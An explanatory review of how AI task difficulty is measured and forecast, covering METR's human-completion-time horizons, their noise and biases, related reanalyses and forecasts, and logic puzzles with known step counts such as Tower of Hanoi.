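Any list of demands depends on assumptions about what abilities exist. Zhou and colleagues adapted theirs from research on human and animal cognition, leaving out human concepts such as working memory that they considered less informative for AI. Most pairs of scales have low or moderate correlations, so they seem to measure different things. But a random forest that used only five of the demands and unguessability scored 0.742 on new benchmarks, almost the same as one that used the full set.

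Zhou and colleagues argue against shortening the list of scales because different scales matter for different models. Logical reasoning was the second most useful rating for predicting the Llama models' results, but it wasn't in the top ten for the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Dropping scales because they didn't help with last year's models could make predictions worse for next year's. This is a good reason to keep a long list, but it also means a predictor trained on one kind of model may not work for another.

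The list also omits some demands that matter for current models. It covers only text, but 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded were errors of visual perception. Like the other human labels, the ratings don't capture the effects of small changes in wording.

The top of each scale also becomes a problem as models improve. The best of the fifteen models often succeeded even at level 5, and the newest of the fifteen date from around the start of 2025. Zhou and colleagues propose adding a second set of descriptions for questions at level 5 and above, so that existing ratings would keep their meaning.

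Human completion time, which the volume scale represents, ranked seventh among the most useful ratings for the Llama models and tenth for OpenAI's, and it wasn't in the top ten for the DeepSeek-R1 models. The time a person needs overlaps with many of the other demands, so it may add little once those are known. It could still be a good measure of difficulty on its own, especially for tasks that take hours, which these benchmarks hardly include.

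## Human completion time on software tasks

The evaluation group METR has timed people on tasks that take from one second to 30 hours, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Human completion time predicts model results on these tasks very well. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the average success rate across models fell by about 7 percentage points each time human time doubled. Human time accounted for 83% of the variation in success between tasks (R² = 0.83), which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.91. The strongest correlation that Kordi and colleagues reported for any label was 0.56.

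### How METR times a task

The 2025 study used 170 tasks from three suites:

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Work out from examples how to convert data to another format, and write a program to do it (56 minutes) |
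| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a program that fine-tunes a language model run as fast as possible |

METR has since enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, mostly by adding to HCAST.

For HCAST, METR hires people who know the field but haven't seen the task before. They average about five years of relevant experience. They get the same instructions as the models and work in the same computer environment. METR pays them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

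A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, which is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted model results better, because one very slow attempt affects it less.

When METR's researchers had no successful attempts to use, they estimated the time themselves from informal test runs and similar tasks. They did this for 21 of the HCAST tasks.

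METR's own employees did the tasks in the SWAA suite, using a web application that could time them to within a fraction of a second. For the RE-Bench suite, METR fixed the time at eight hours and counted a model as successful if it matched the average score of people who had worked for about that long.

Estimating completion times from only successful attempts makes hard tasks look shorter. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. If four people try a task and three give up, its estimate is the time of the one who finished, who was probably the best suited to it. But some of the failures had little to do with difficulty, since the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task.

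Human time also depends on how well the person knows the code. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from one of METR's software projects. On the four problems with times for both groups, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the project. One problem took the staff 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

The models' results fit the contractors' times better than the staff's. Adding simple comments to ten files took the staff less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and models failed in all of about 30 attempts. The sample is tiny, but the differences are large. In the 2025 results, a sixteenfold difference in time (four doublings) corresponds to a difference of nearly 30 percentage points in average success.

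### Noise in the times

In a research note from March 2026, METR estimated how noisy the times are. It compared the times of people who had succeeded at the same task to measure the noise in single attempts, and it checked researchers' estimates against tasks that people later completed under timed conditions. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of roughly 3 of the true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4. A two-hour task could therefore easily have an estimate of 45 minutes or five hours.

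Averaging several attempts reduces the noise. Under METR's noise model, the geometric mean of three successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time. But the "true length" is also based on people's successful attempts, so these figures don't account for errors that affect every attempt, such as those from leaving out failures.

METR also points out that the longest times are probably too long, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Kwa and colleagues expected them to be too short, because people fail most often on long tasks and failed attempts don't count. Both effects are plausible, and it isn't clear which is larger.

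The damage from noise depends on the range of times. Suppose the true lengths are spread evenly on a log scale, so that there are as many tasks between one and two hours as between two and four. METR's noise figures then imply these reliabilities:

| True lengths | Geometric mean of three attempts | Researcher's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 30 hours | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 0.44 | 0.13 |

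An estimate that is off by a factor of four can still distinguish a one-minute task from an all-day one, but it is nearly useless for ranking tasks that take between one and four hours.

### Human time and difficulty estimated from models

BRIDGE, a February 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, compares human completion time with IRT difficulty instead of with plain success rates. It uses results from METR's 170 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and GDPval (work tasks from 44 occupations).

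Liu and colleagues first fitted a two-parameter IRT model to all the results together. They didn't use human times in this step. They then fitted a straight line to the METR tasks:

log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

Human completion time rose 2.26-fold with each unit of difficulty, with an R² of 0.81. A task three units harder than a typical ten-minute task would take a person about 11.5 times as long (2.26³), or just under two hours.

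Predictions for individual tasks are still rough. If METR's times had the even spread from 1 second to 30 hours used in the table above, an R² of 0.81 would leave a typical error of about a factor of four.

The fitted line also predicts human times for tasks that METR never timed. On SWE-bench Verified, the median prediction increased with each time band and was about the right length. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimated times from the task descriptions, but their estimates varied too little and matched the bands less well than the line's predictions.

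The match in size is slightly puzzling, though, because the SWE-bench bands assume an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code, while METR's times are for people who haven't. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors do four repairs from the under-15-minute band, the repairs took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. One would therefore expect predictions based on METR's times to be longer than the bands suggest, at least for the easiest repairs.

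On Cybench, the predictions had an R² of 0.45 with the time until the first human entrant solved each challenge, and 92.3% of them were between half and twice the actual time. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped on a log scale, these figures imply that the actual times didn't vary much, so even guessing the same time for every challenge would have been within a factor of two about 80% of the time. The sample must also be small, since 92.3% is 12 out of 13, or a multiple such as 24 out of 26.

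Liu and colleagues also left out every Cybench challenge that no model had solved. This was statistically reasonable, because results can't show how hard a task is for models if all of them fail it. But it also excluded any challenge that people solve in ten minutes and no model can solve, which would be the clearest evidence against using human time as a measure of model difficulty.

Liu and colleagues converted the ability of the best model in each two-month period into human time. The length of task that such a model could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every six months, close to the seven months that Kwa and colleagues had found. The two estimates are only partly independent, because the conversion to human time relies on METR's tasks and times, although Liu and colleagues describe their result as independent validation.

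### How much comes from the range of times

The high correlations could come mostly from the difference between tasks that take seconds and tasks that take hours. A commenter on LessWrong, the online forum where METR announced its 2025 study, calculated R² within each suite and got 0.27 for SWAA, 0.48 for HCAST and 0.01 for RE-Bench. These values are for success rates, but BRIDGE used the same tasks and many of the same models, so its task difficulties would probably show a similar pattern.

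The RE-Bench figure is uninformative because all seven tasks have times of about eight hours, which leaves almost no variation to predict from. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, argued that the straight-line fit looked good only for SWAA and would have a very low R² for longer tasks. A commenter who reran the analysis on METR's public data also got 0.48 for HCAST, which gives that figure some independent support, and got 0.51 for HCAST and RE-Bench together. The rerun didn't cover SWAA alone, so the 0.27 for SWAA is less certain.

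Removing the tasks that take seconds therefore lowers R² from 0.83 to 0.51, which means the absolute correlation falls from 0.91 to 0.71. Spearman correlations from the same discussion were almost identical, at −0.90 and −0.71. A large part of BRIDGE's 0.81 presumably also comes from the range of completion times.

This doesn't make the relationship an artifact. If SWAA tasks were easier for a reason unrelated to time, such as their multiple-choice format, the slope should be flatter among the longer tasks alone. It was practically the same, with success falling 7.6 percentage points per doubling of human completion time, compared with 7.2 for all the tasks. This fits range restriction, which lowers a correlation without changing the slope. The format may still matter a little, because Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success between the two suites, and there are too few tasks of intermediate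 length to show whether the change is gradual.

HCAST alone also covers a very wide range of completion times. If these times were spread evenly on a log scale from one minute to 30 hours, its correlation of 0.69 would fall to just under 0.2 among tasks that take one to four hours. That would be no higher than the correlations for most of the labels that Kordi and colleagues tested.

Human completion time seems to predict what is hard for models better than school grades and step counts do mainly because METR's tasks cover a much wider range of difficulty. The tasks take humans from one second to 30 hours, a range of nearly 17 doublings. Over that range, the trend is clear despite noise in the times and differences between tasks of similar length.

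Another reason for the trend is that longer tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake, as do GSM8K problems with more steps. METR's tasks extend this pattern to work ranging from a single choice to days of effort.

METR's choice of tasks also strengthens the link between human completion time and model success. METR wrote the SWAA questions without seeing how models did on them, and most HCAST tasks are meant to be realistic rather than as hard as possible. Many benchmarks keep only the items that models fail, which removes the easy tasks on which people and models agree.

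### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Both METR and BRIDGE assume that difficulty for models rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption using 26 AI models' results on the enlarged collection of 228 tasks. Experts supplied the times for 29% of these tasks because people's attempts had not produced usable ones.

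Their main statistical model predicts the log odds of success as

ability − slope × difficulty

where the slope is the same for all the AI models. A task's difficulty has three parts: a curve that depends on human time, an adjustment shared by closely related tasks, and an adjustment for that task alone. The curve is a monotone spline, which joins several smooth pieces and can level off but never fall. It can therefore follow the data instead of being forced into a straight line.

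The fitted curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for models than a 3-minute one. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They kept related tasks in the same group, so that the curve wasn't tested on near-copies of the tasks it was fitted to. The curve did better than the straight line on all twelve accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models about as strong as GPT-4, which succeed about half the time on tasks of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curve and the straight line gave almost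 the same predictions.

Nguyen and Fithian took the human times as correct and didn't try to explain the flat stretch. One possible cause is the time people spend getting started. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent between 25% and 75% of their time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If some tasks have longer instructions, their human times will be longer without the work being harder.

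A fixed delay on every task would make the curve steeper. If each task began with four minutes of reading, one minute of work would take five minutes in total and six minutes of work would take ten, so a sixfold difference in work would appear as a twofold difference in time. The time spent getting started can therefore explain the flat stretch only if it is much longer on some tasks than on others, and nobody seems to have measured it separately.

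Another possibility is that the tasks at these lengths happen to be of different kinds. The collection is small enough for this to matter at other lengths too. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in the original collection took between one and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of those that took one to two hours and none of those that took two to four. The post suggests that the model failed the longer tasks because most were hacking contests, which Anthropic may have avoided training it to do. If so, the drop was due more to the tasks' subject than to their length.

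### Differences between tasks of the same length

Two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time correctly places these tasks near the edge of GPT-5's ability, but it doesn't predict which ones the model will solve.

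Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole collection. Repeated attempts by the same model at a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. This would have happened about 60% of the time if human time captured everything that mattered about the task.

Kwa and colleagues identified one cause, which they call messiness. They checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 complications common in real work, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. On HCAST, each additional complication lowered success by about 8 percentage points relative to what human time predicted, roughly as much as doubling the human time. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that human time did not. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because they chose complications they already expected to make tasks harder for models.

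Properties of the code can predict whether a model will succeed at a software repair, without human completion times. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) analyzed 45,769 repair tasks that Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted, usually several times each. The model solved half of the tasks on every attempt and never solved about a third. Using 54 measurements of each task, they could predict success with an AUROC of 0.863. The best predictors were how scattered the necessary changes were and how large the surrounding code base was.

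That figure is probably too optimistic for unfamiliar projects. Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task, with about 29 tasks per project, so the same projects appeared in both the training and test data. Their predictor could have learned which projects were hard for the model. It also used measurements of the correct repair, which aren't available until someone has solved the problem. Still, a repair scattered across a large code base would presumably take a person longer too, so these properties may partly explain why human completion time predicts what is hard for models.

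Human time is also less informative outside software. Liu and colleagues found a discrimination of 3.92 for METR's tasks but only 1.10 for GDPval's, so a model whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty would have a 98% chance of succeeding on a METR task and a 75% chance on a GDPval task. Even accurate predictions of human time would separate success from failure much less sharply on GDPval. Grading errors may explain some of this difference, because Gemini 3 Pro judged the GDPval answers.

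METR's tasks also avoid some of the models' worst weaknesses. Models can complete every HCAST task by typing commands and editing text, and most of the tasks don't involve images. Zhang and colleagues used image puzzles that take people about half a minute, and the leading models failed all the loop-counting ones. Based on METR's results, one would expect a leading model of mid-2026 to succeed almost every time on tasks that short.

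## Forecasting capability from human task times

Forecasters plot models' time horizons against their release dates and extend the trend into the future. To get the horizons, METR fits a separate curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ln(horizon) − ln(task time))))

This is the two-parameter IRT formula, with the log of the horizon as the ability and the log of human time as the difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the model and not to the task. Rearranging it gives the length of task that the model completes with any probability p:

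horizon at p = horizon × (1/p − 1)^(1/slope)

METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and the slope of its curve was about 0.6. For an 80% chance of success, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25^(1/0.6) is about 0.099, so the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. With a slope of 1, it would be three hours. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR points out that some work is worth automating only if a model succeeds at least 98% of the time. By the same formula, the 98% horizon is about one minute, though METR has too few tasks to measure such high success rates reliably.

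The slope also affects the 50% horizon. In its March 2026 research note, METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. The better results lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Under the formula, failures on very easy tasks are extremely unlikely, so a few of them flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task time. None of the tasks took people more than 30 hours, so there was little data on long tasks to correct this.

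### The trend and what is hard to measure

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model then had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

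To extend the trend, a forecaster multiplies the current horizon by 2^(months / doubling time). A 27-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours after a year if it doubled every 3.6 months, or about 89 hours if it doubled every seven. It would reach 167 hours, or one month of full-time work, around September 2027 at the faster rate and June 2028 at the slower one, compared with 2030 in the forecast from the 2025 trend.

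These dates depend on human times that METR increasingly has to estimate. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new collection are estimates.

Work that requires judgment is harder still to measure. METR asked models to design AI evaluations and had its staff score them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the designs useful, although Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR can't yet fit a reliable trend to such tasks because there are only a few of them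 and staff ratings of quality don't easily convert into a length of human work.

### How errors in human times affect forecasts

METR thinks its human times are probably longer than experts would need, because the people it hires know less about each task than professionals who do similar work every day. If every time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too. The trend line would shift up on a log scale, but its slope would not change, so the doubling time would stay the same. A forecast date would be too early by one doubling time, or 3.6 months at the current rate. Even a tenfold error would shift the date by only 3.3 doubling times, which is about a year at the current rate and nearly two years at the 2025 rate.

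An error that grows with task length changes the measured doubling time. Suppose the recorded human times are correct for one-hour tasks but twice the true time for tasks recorded as 27 hours. A measured rise in the horizon from 1 to 27 hours is then 4.75 doublings, but the true rise is from 1 to 13.5 hours, or 3.75 doublings. If the measured doubling time were 3.6 months, the true one would be about 4.6 months. In general, if recorded time is proportional to true time raised to the power k, the measured growth rate is k times the true one.

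The same error would matter much less over the full history of the trend, because only one of the roughly fifteen doublings from three seconds to 27 hours would be false. Claims that progress has recently sped up are more vulnerable to it because they rest on fewer doublings, all of them among long tasks. In METR's January note, the author credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks had no timed human attempts, so a systematic error in their estimated times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

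ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times matter by rerunning METR's analysis under different assumptions. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable:

- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
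- Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.
- Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.

A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would move a forecast date by about four months at the current rate.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that might change the doubling time. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the times for easy ones. Horizons would then be growing faster than METR's chart shows. Checking this would require data from METR.

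Random noise in the human times can also distort estimates of recent growth, even if the errors don't favor either direction. The longest recorded times are probably too long, and noise makes the fitted curve shallower. Both effects tend to raise the 50% horizons of the strongest models, while the shallower curve lowers 80% horizons. METR estimated this distortion by adding extra noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. It also checked how much the results depended on tasks whose instructions or solutions were public.

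| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours | About 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Adjusted for noise | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | About 51 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 1 minute |

The noise adjustment is very uncertain, and METR couldn't rule out any reduction in the 50% horizon between zero and 60%. The adjustment made little difference to the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. If it is right, noise had inflated only the newest horizons, so growth in early 2026 looked faster than it was. Opus 4.6's horizon was lower on private tasks mostly because it scored high on the public RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, so the gap seems to show how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon estimate.

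The choice of tasks can affect the estimated doubling time more than errors in the human times do. When METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, the number of tasks that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This 18% drop was larger than the effect of any of ErnestScribbler's variations.

### Differences between tasks of the same length

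METR's formula treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. A February 2026 reanalysis on LessWrong, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, drops this assumption. It uses an IRT model in which a task's difficulty is a linear function of the log of human time plus a random term. One standard deviation of the random term is equivalent to a 4.7-fold change in task length, so a one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than expected for its length would be as hard for models as a typical task of nearly five hours.

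When difficulty varies widely among tasks of the same length, two definitions of an 80% horizon give different results. The typical horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on randomly chosen tasks of that length. They differ because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on a ten-minute task of average difficulty, or log odds of 1.39. If its log odds are 2 higher on half of all ten-minute tasks and 2 lower on the other half, its chances are 97% and 35%, and its average success rate is 66%.

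For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis puts the typical 80% horizon at 21.1 minutes and the marginal one at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's own figure of about 15 minutes. The difference would matter to someone deciding whether to give a model a new task, who would usually want the marginal figure.

However, the spread in difficulty is too small to produce the reported 26-fold gap by itself. If all tasks had the same discrimination, a standard deviation in difficulty equivalent to a 4.7-fold change in task length could make the marginal horizon at most about 3.7 times shorter than the typical one. The reanalysis also lets discrimination vary between tasks, which may explain the rest, because a model needs a much larger advantage to be reliable on tasks with low discrimination.

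Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's 2025 study, also questioned the low marginal figures in a reply to the post. For what seemed to be Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis estimated a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42 minutes. Kwa argued that METR's method comes closer to measuring the marginal horizon, because it fits each curve to every attempt at tasks of a given length, including the unusually hard ones.

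A statistician who works with METR agreed that the marginal definition is the right one, but a similar model the statistician had built gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The statistician suspected the reanalysis had counted errors in METR's estimated times as real differences in difficulty. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them.

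This objection is reasonable, but noise in the human times probably doesn't explain most of the spread. Even if every human time were a researcher's estimate, the noise that METR found in such estimates would account for less than half of the variance in unexplained difficulty. The remaining standard deviation would be equivalent to about a threefold change in task length.

### Whether the doubling time will stay constant

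The February reanalysis also modeled the growth of ability over time with four curves: a straight line, which means a constant doubling time, a quadratic and a power law, which both speed up, and a curve that levels off. All four fit the data up to December 2025 about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The curve that levels off almost never reached a one-month horizon.

Kwa replied that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When the post's author added the older models, the four curves still fit about equally well, although every smooth curve fit poorly at a bend in the trend around 2024. More accurate human times wouldn't show which curve is right, because the curves differ mainly in their predictions for models that don't exist yet.

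The choice strongly affects long-range forecasts. METR's January note describes a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which one setting controls how quickly the doublings speed up. Changing that setting alone can move the forecast date for the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050. The disagreement over typical and marginal horizons has a modest effect by comparison. In one scenario in the reanalysis, which gave equal weight to the two accelerating curves, it moved the forecast date by about 0.9 years.

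### Horizons in other domains

A model's software horizon is a poor guide to how long a task it can complete in another domain. In July 2025, METR applied its method to other benchmarks and found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models had trouble perceiving the screen. At those ratios, a model with a 12-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes for visual computer use. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, visual computer use would trail software by 19 to 24 months.

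In some domains, length isn't a useful measure of difficulty. METR found that the length of a video barely predicted how hard questions about it were for models, which makes sense because a question about a two-hour film may depend on a single scene. Even in software, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and models' success on them. In its January note, METR treats price as a decent substitute for hours of work and doesn't explain this result.

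Growth rates may also differ between domains. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools, though that benchmark had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI points out that answers in programming and mathematics are easy to check automatically, which makes both subjects well suited to reinforcement learning. A doubling time of 3.6 months for checkable software tasks may therefore be too short for work that is hard to grade.

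### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest software time horizon METR would report at the end of the year. The best model measured so far was Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Extending the trend from 2019 to 2025 gave a little under 20 hours, but Cotra set her median at 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th to 80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours.

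By March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the first forecast much too conservative. Cotra, who had joined METR, now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured. The confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra relied more on individual results. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, and other AI agents had built programs that would take people weeks or months.

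So far, the January forecast looks better. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is close to Cotra's original median, and another six weeks at the current rate would raise it only to about 35. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks, while Cotra was predicting results on the kinds of task in the old collection.

The revision may have come out so high partly because it started from too long a time horizon for Opus 4.6. At the current growth rate, a horizon of 12 hours in February would reach about 68 hours by November and roughly 100 by the end of the year. The 5 hours 20 minutes that METR found with private tasks and a noise adjustment would reach about 30 hours by November. The new tasks may also be harder for models than old tasks of the same length would have been.

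Cotra also raised a deeper problem with using human time for very long tasks. Many month-long software projects are collections of shorter tasks, much as a long arithmetic test is a collection of short problems. If a model can do the pieces and keep track of how they fit together, a project that takes people a year may be only slightly harder for it than one that takes a month. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead. By that measure, a project that splits cleanly into a hundred parts would be much shorter, while a debugging task that only one person can work on at a time would be the same length.

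### Forecasts that don't use human times

One can also forecast progress without human difficulty labels. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies something close to the two-parameter IRT formula to whole benchmarks, using a model's score on each benchmark in place of its chance of answering a question correctly.

The fit estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination from the scores alone. Forecasters can compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link them. If two benchmarks each have a discrimination of 1, and a model scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second, the second is two units harder. A newer model that scores 73% on the second benchmark has a capability two units higher than the first model's. Forecasters can plot these capabilities against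 release dates and extend the trend, as they do with time horizons.

This method avoids errors in human times, including errors that grow with task length. Its results still depend on which benchmarks the researchers include, so a collection dominated by mathematics would mostly track progress in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses this method to put models on a single scale.

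The units of a capability scale with an arbitrary zero and unit size have no meaning outside the benchmarks, so an employer can't tell from a forecast of a ten-point rise which work a model could take over. A predicted score on a familiar benchmark is easier to interpret, but only until models approach 100% on it. Nguyen and Fithian note that time horizons express capability in interpretable units, though their results suggest that equal ratios of human time don't always mean equal steps in difficulty.

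Some forecasters convert index scores into METR horizons to express capability in hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such conversions with data on model performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts OpenAI's horizon at 16 minutes, after an adjustment, and Google's at nine minutes, so the converted horizons must have been roughly nine and six hours.

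The conversion may be wrong, or the companies' everyday work may be harder for models than METR's tasks of the same length. The ratios alone don't show which explanation is right. If the gap were constant, the growth rate would still be useful for forecasting real work, with a delay of about five doublings. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the converted trend predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the difference continues, forecasts of real work based on the doubling time from METR's tasks will be less accurate the further ahead they extend.

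## Puzzles with a known number of steps

The step counts in GSM8K and MATH depend on how one author wrote the solution. Some logic puzzles avoid this problem because anyone can compute the minimum number of moves needed to solve them. A researcher can also make such a puzzle longer without changing its rules.

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of disks of different sizes on one of them. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take just over a million.

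In the river crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat that can't travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Three pairs need 11 crossings in a boat that holds two.

### Four puzzles and a collapse in accuracy

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested language models on these two puzzles and two others in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). In checker jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row have to swap sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. Each had 25 attempts at every puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked the moves. An attempt failed if it included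 an illegal move, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest.

On small puzzles, models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero. Reasoning length rose with puzzle size, then started to fall near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. This drop in length was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

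Within each puzzle, accuracy fell as the number of moves rose, but the number of moves didn't predict which puzzles were harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but it failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Models also solved more than half of Hanoi puzzles that take around 100 moves, while they failed checker jumping at 24 moves. A move in one puzzle can be harder than a move in another, just as the steps in MATH solutions vary in difficulty.

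### What a step count combines

Measuring difficulty by the number of steps mixes up three quantities: the length of the written answer, the amount of searching needed to find it, and the chance of an error at each step.

Tower of Hanoi has long answers but needs no search, because a simple rule gives every move. If the player writes the move number in binary, the position of the rightmost 1, counting from the right, is the number of the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so it uses disk 3. River crossing with three pairs has a short answer, but a player who doesn't already know it has to try different groups of passengers and back out of dead ends. Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, gives this difference as the reason Claude could solve the longer puzzle but not the shorter one.

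The 11-move crossing has a far smaller search space than eight-disk Hanoi. Six people and a boat have at most 2^7, or 128, arrangements, while eight disks have 3^8, or 6,561. Shojaee and colleagues argue from this that search can't be the explanation. But the size of the search space matters only to a solver that searches, and a model can solve Hanoi without searching if it has learned the rule.

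They suggest that river-crossing examples are scarce on the web. Chan found plenty of solutions for three pairs under the puzzle's usual names, "missionaries and cannibals" and "jealous husbands", and models seemed to do much better when the prompt used one of those names. If so, familiarity does matter, but the unusual wording about actors and agents hindered the models, rather than a lack of examples.

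The chance of a slip matters most for long answers. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its slips are independent, it completes t steps without a slip with probability p^t. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of getting through the 1,023 moves of ten-disk Hanoi is 0.999^1023, or about 36%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s:

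steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% success rate, this gives a task length of 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy per step and 6,931 steps at 99.99%. An accuracy gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point per step lets a model complete a task ten times longer at the same success rate.

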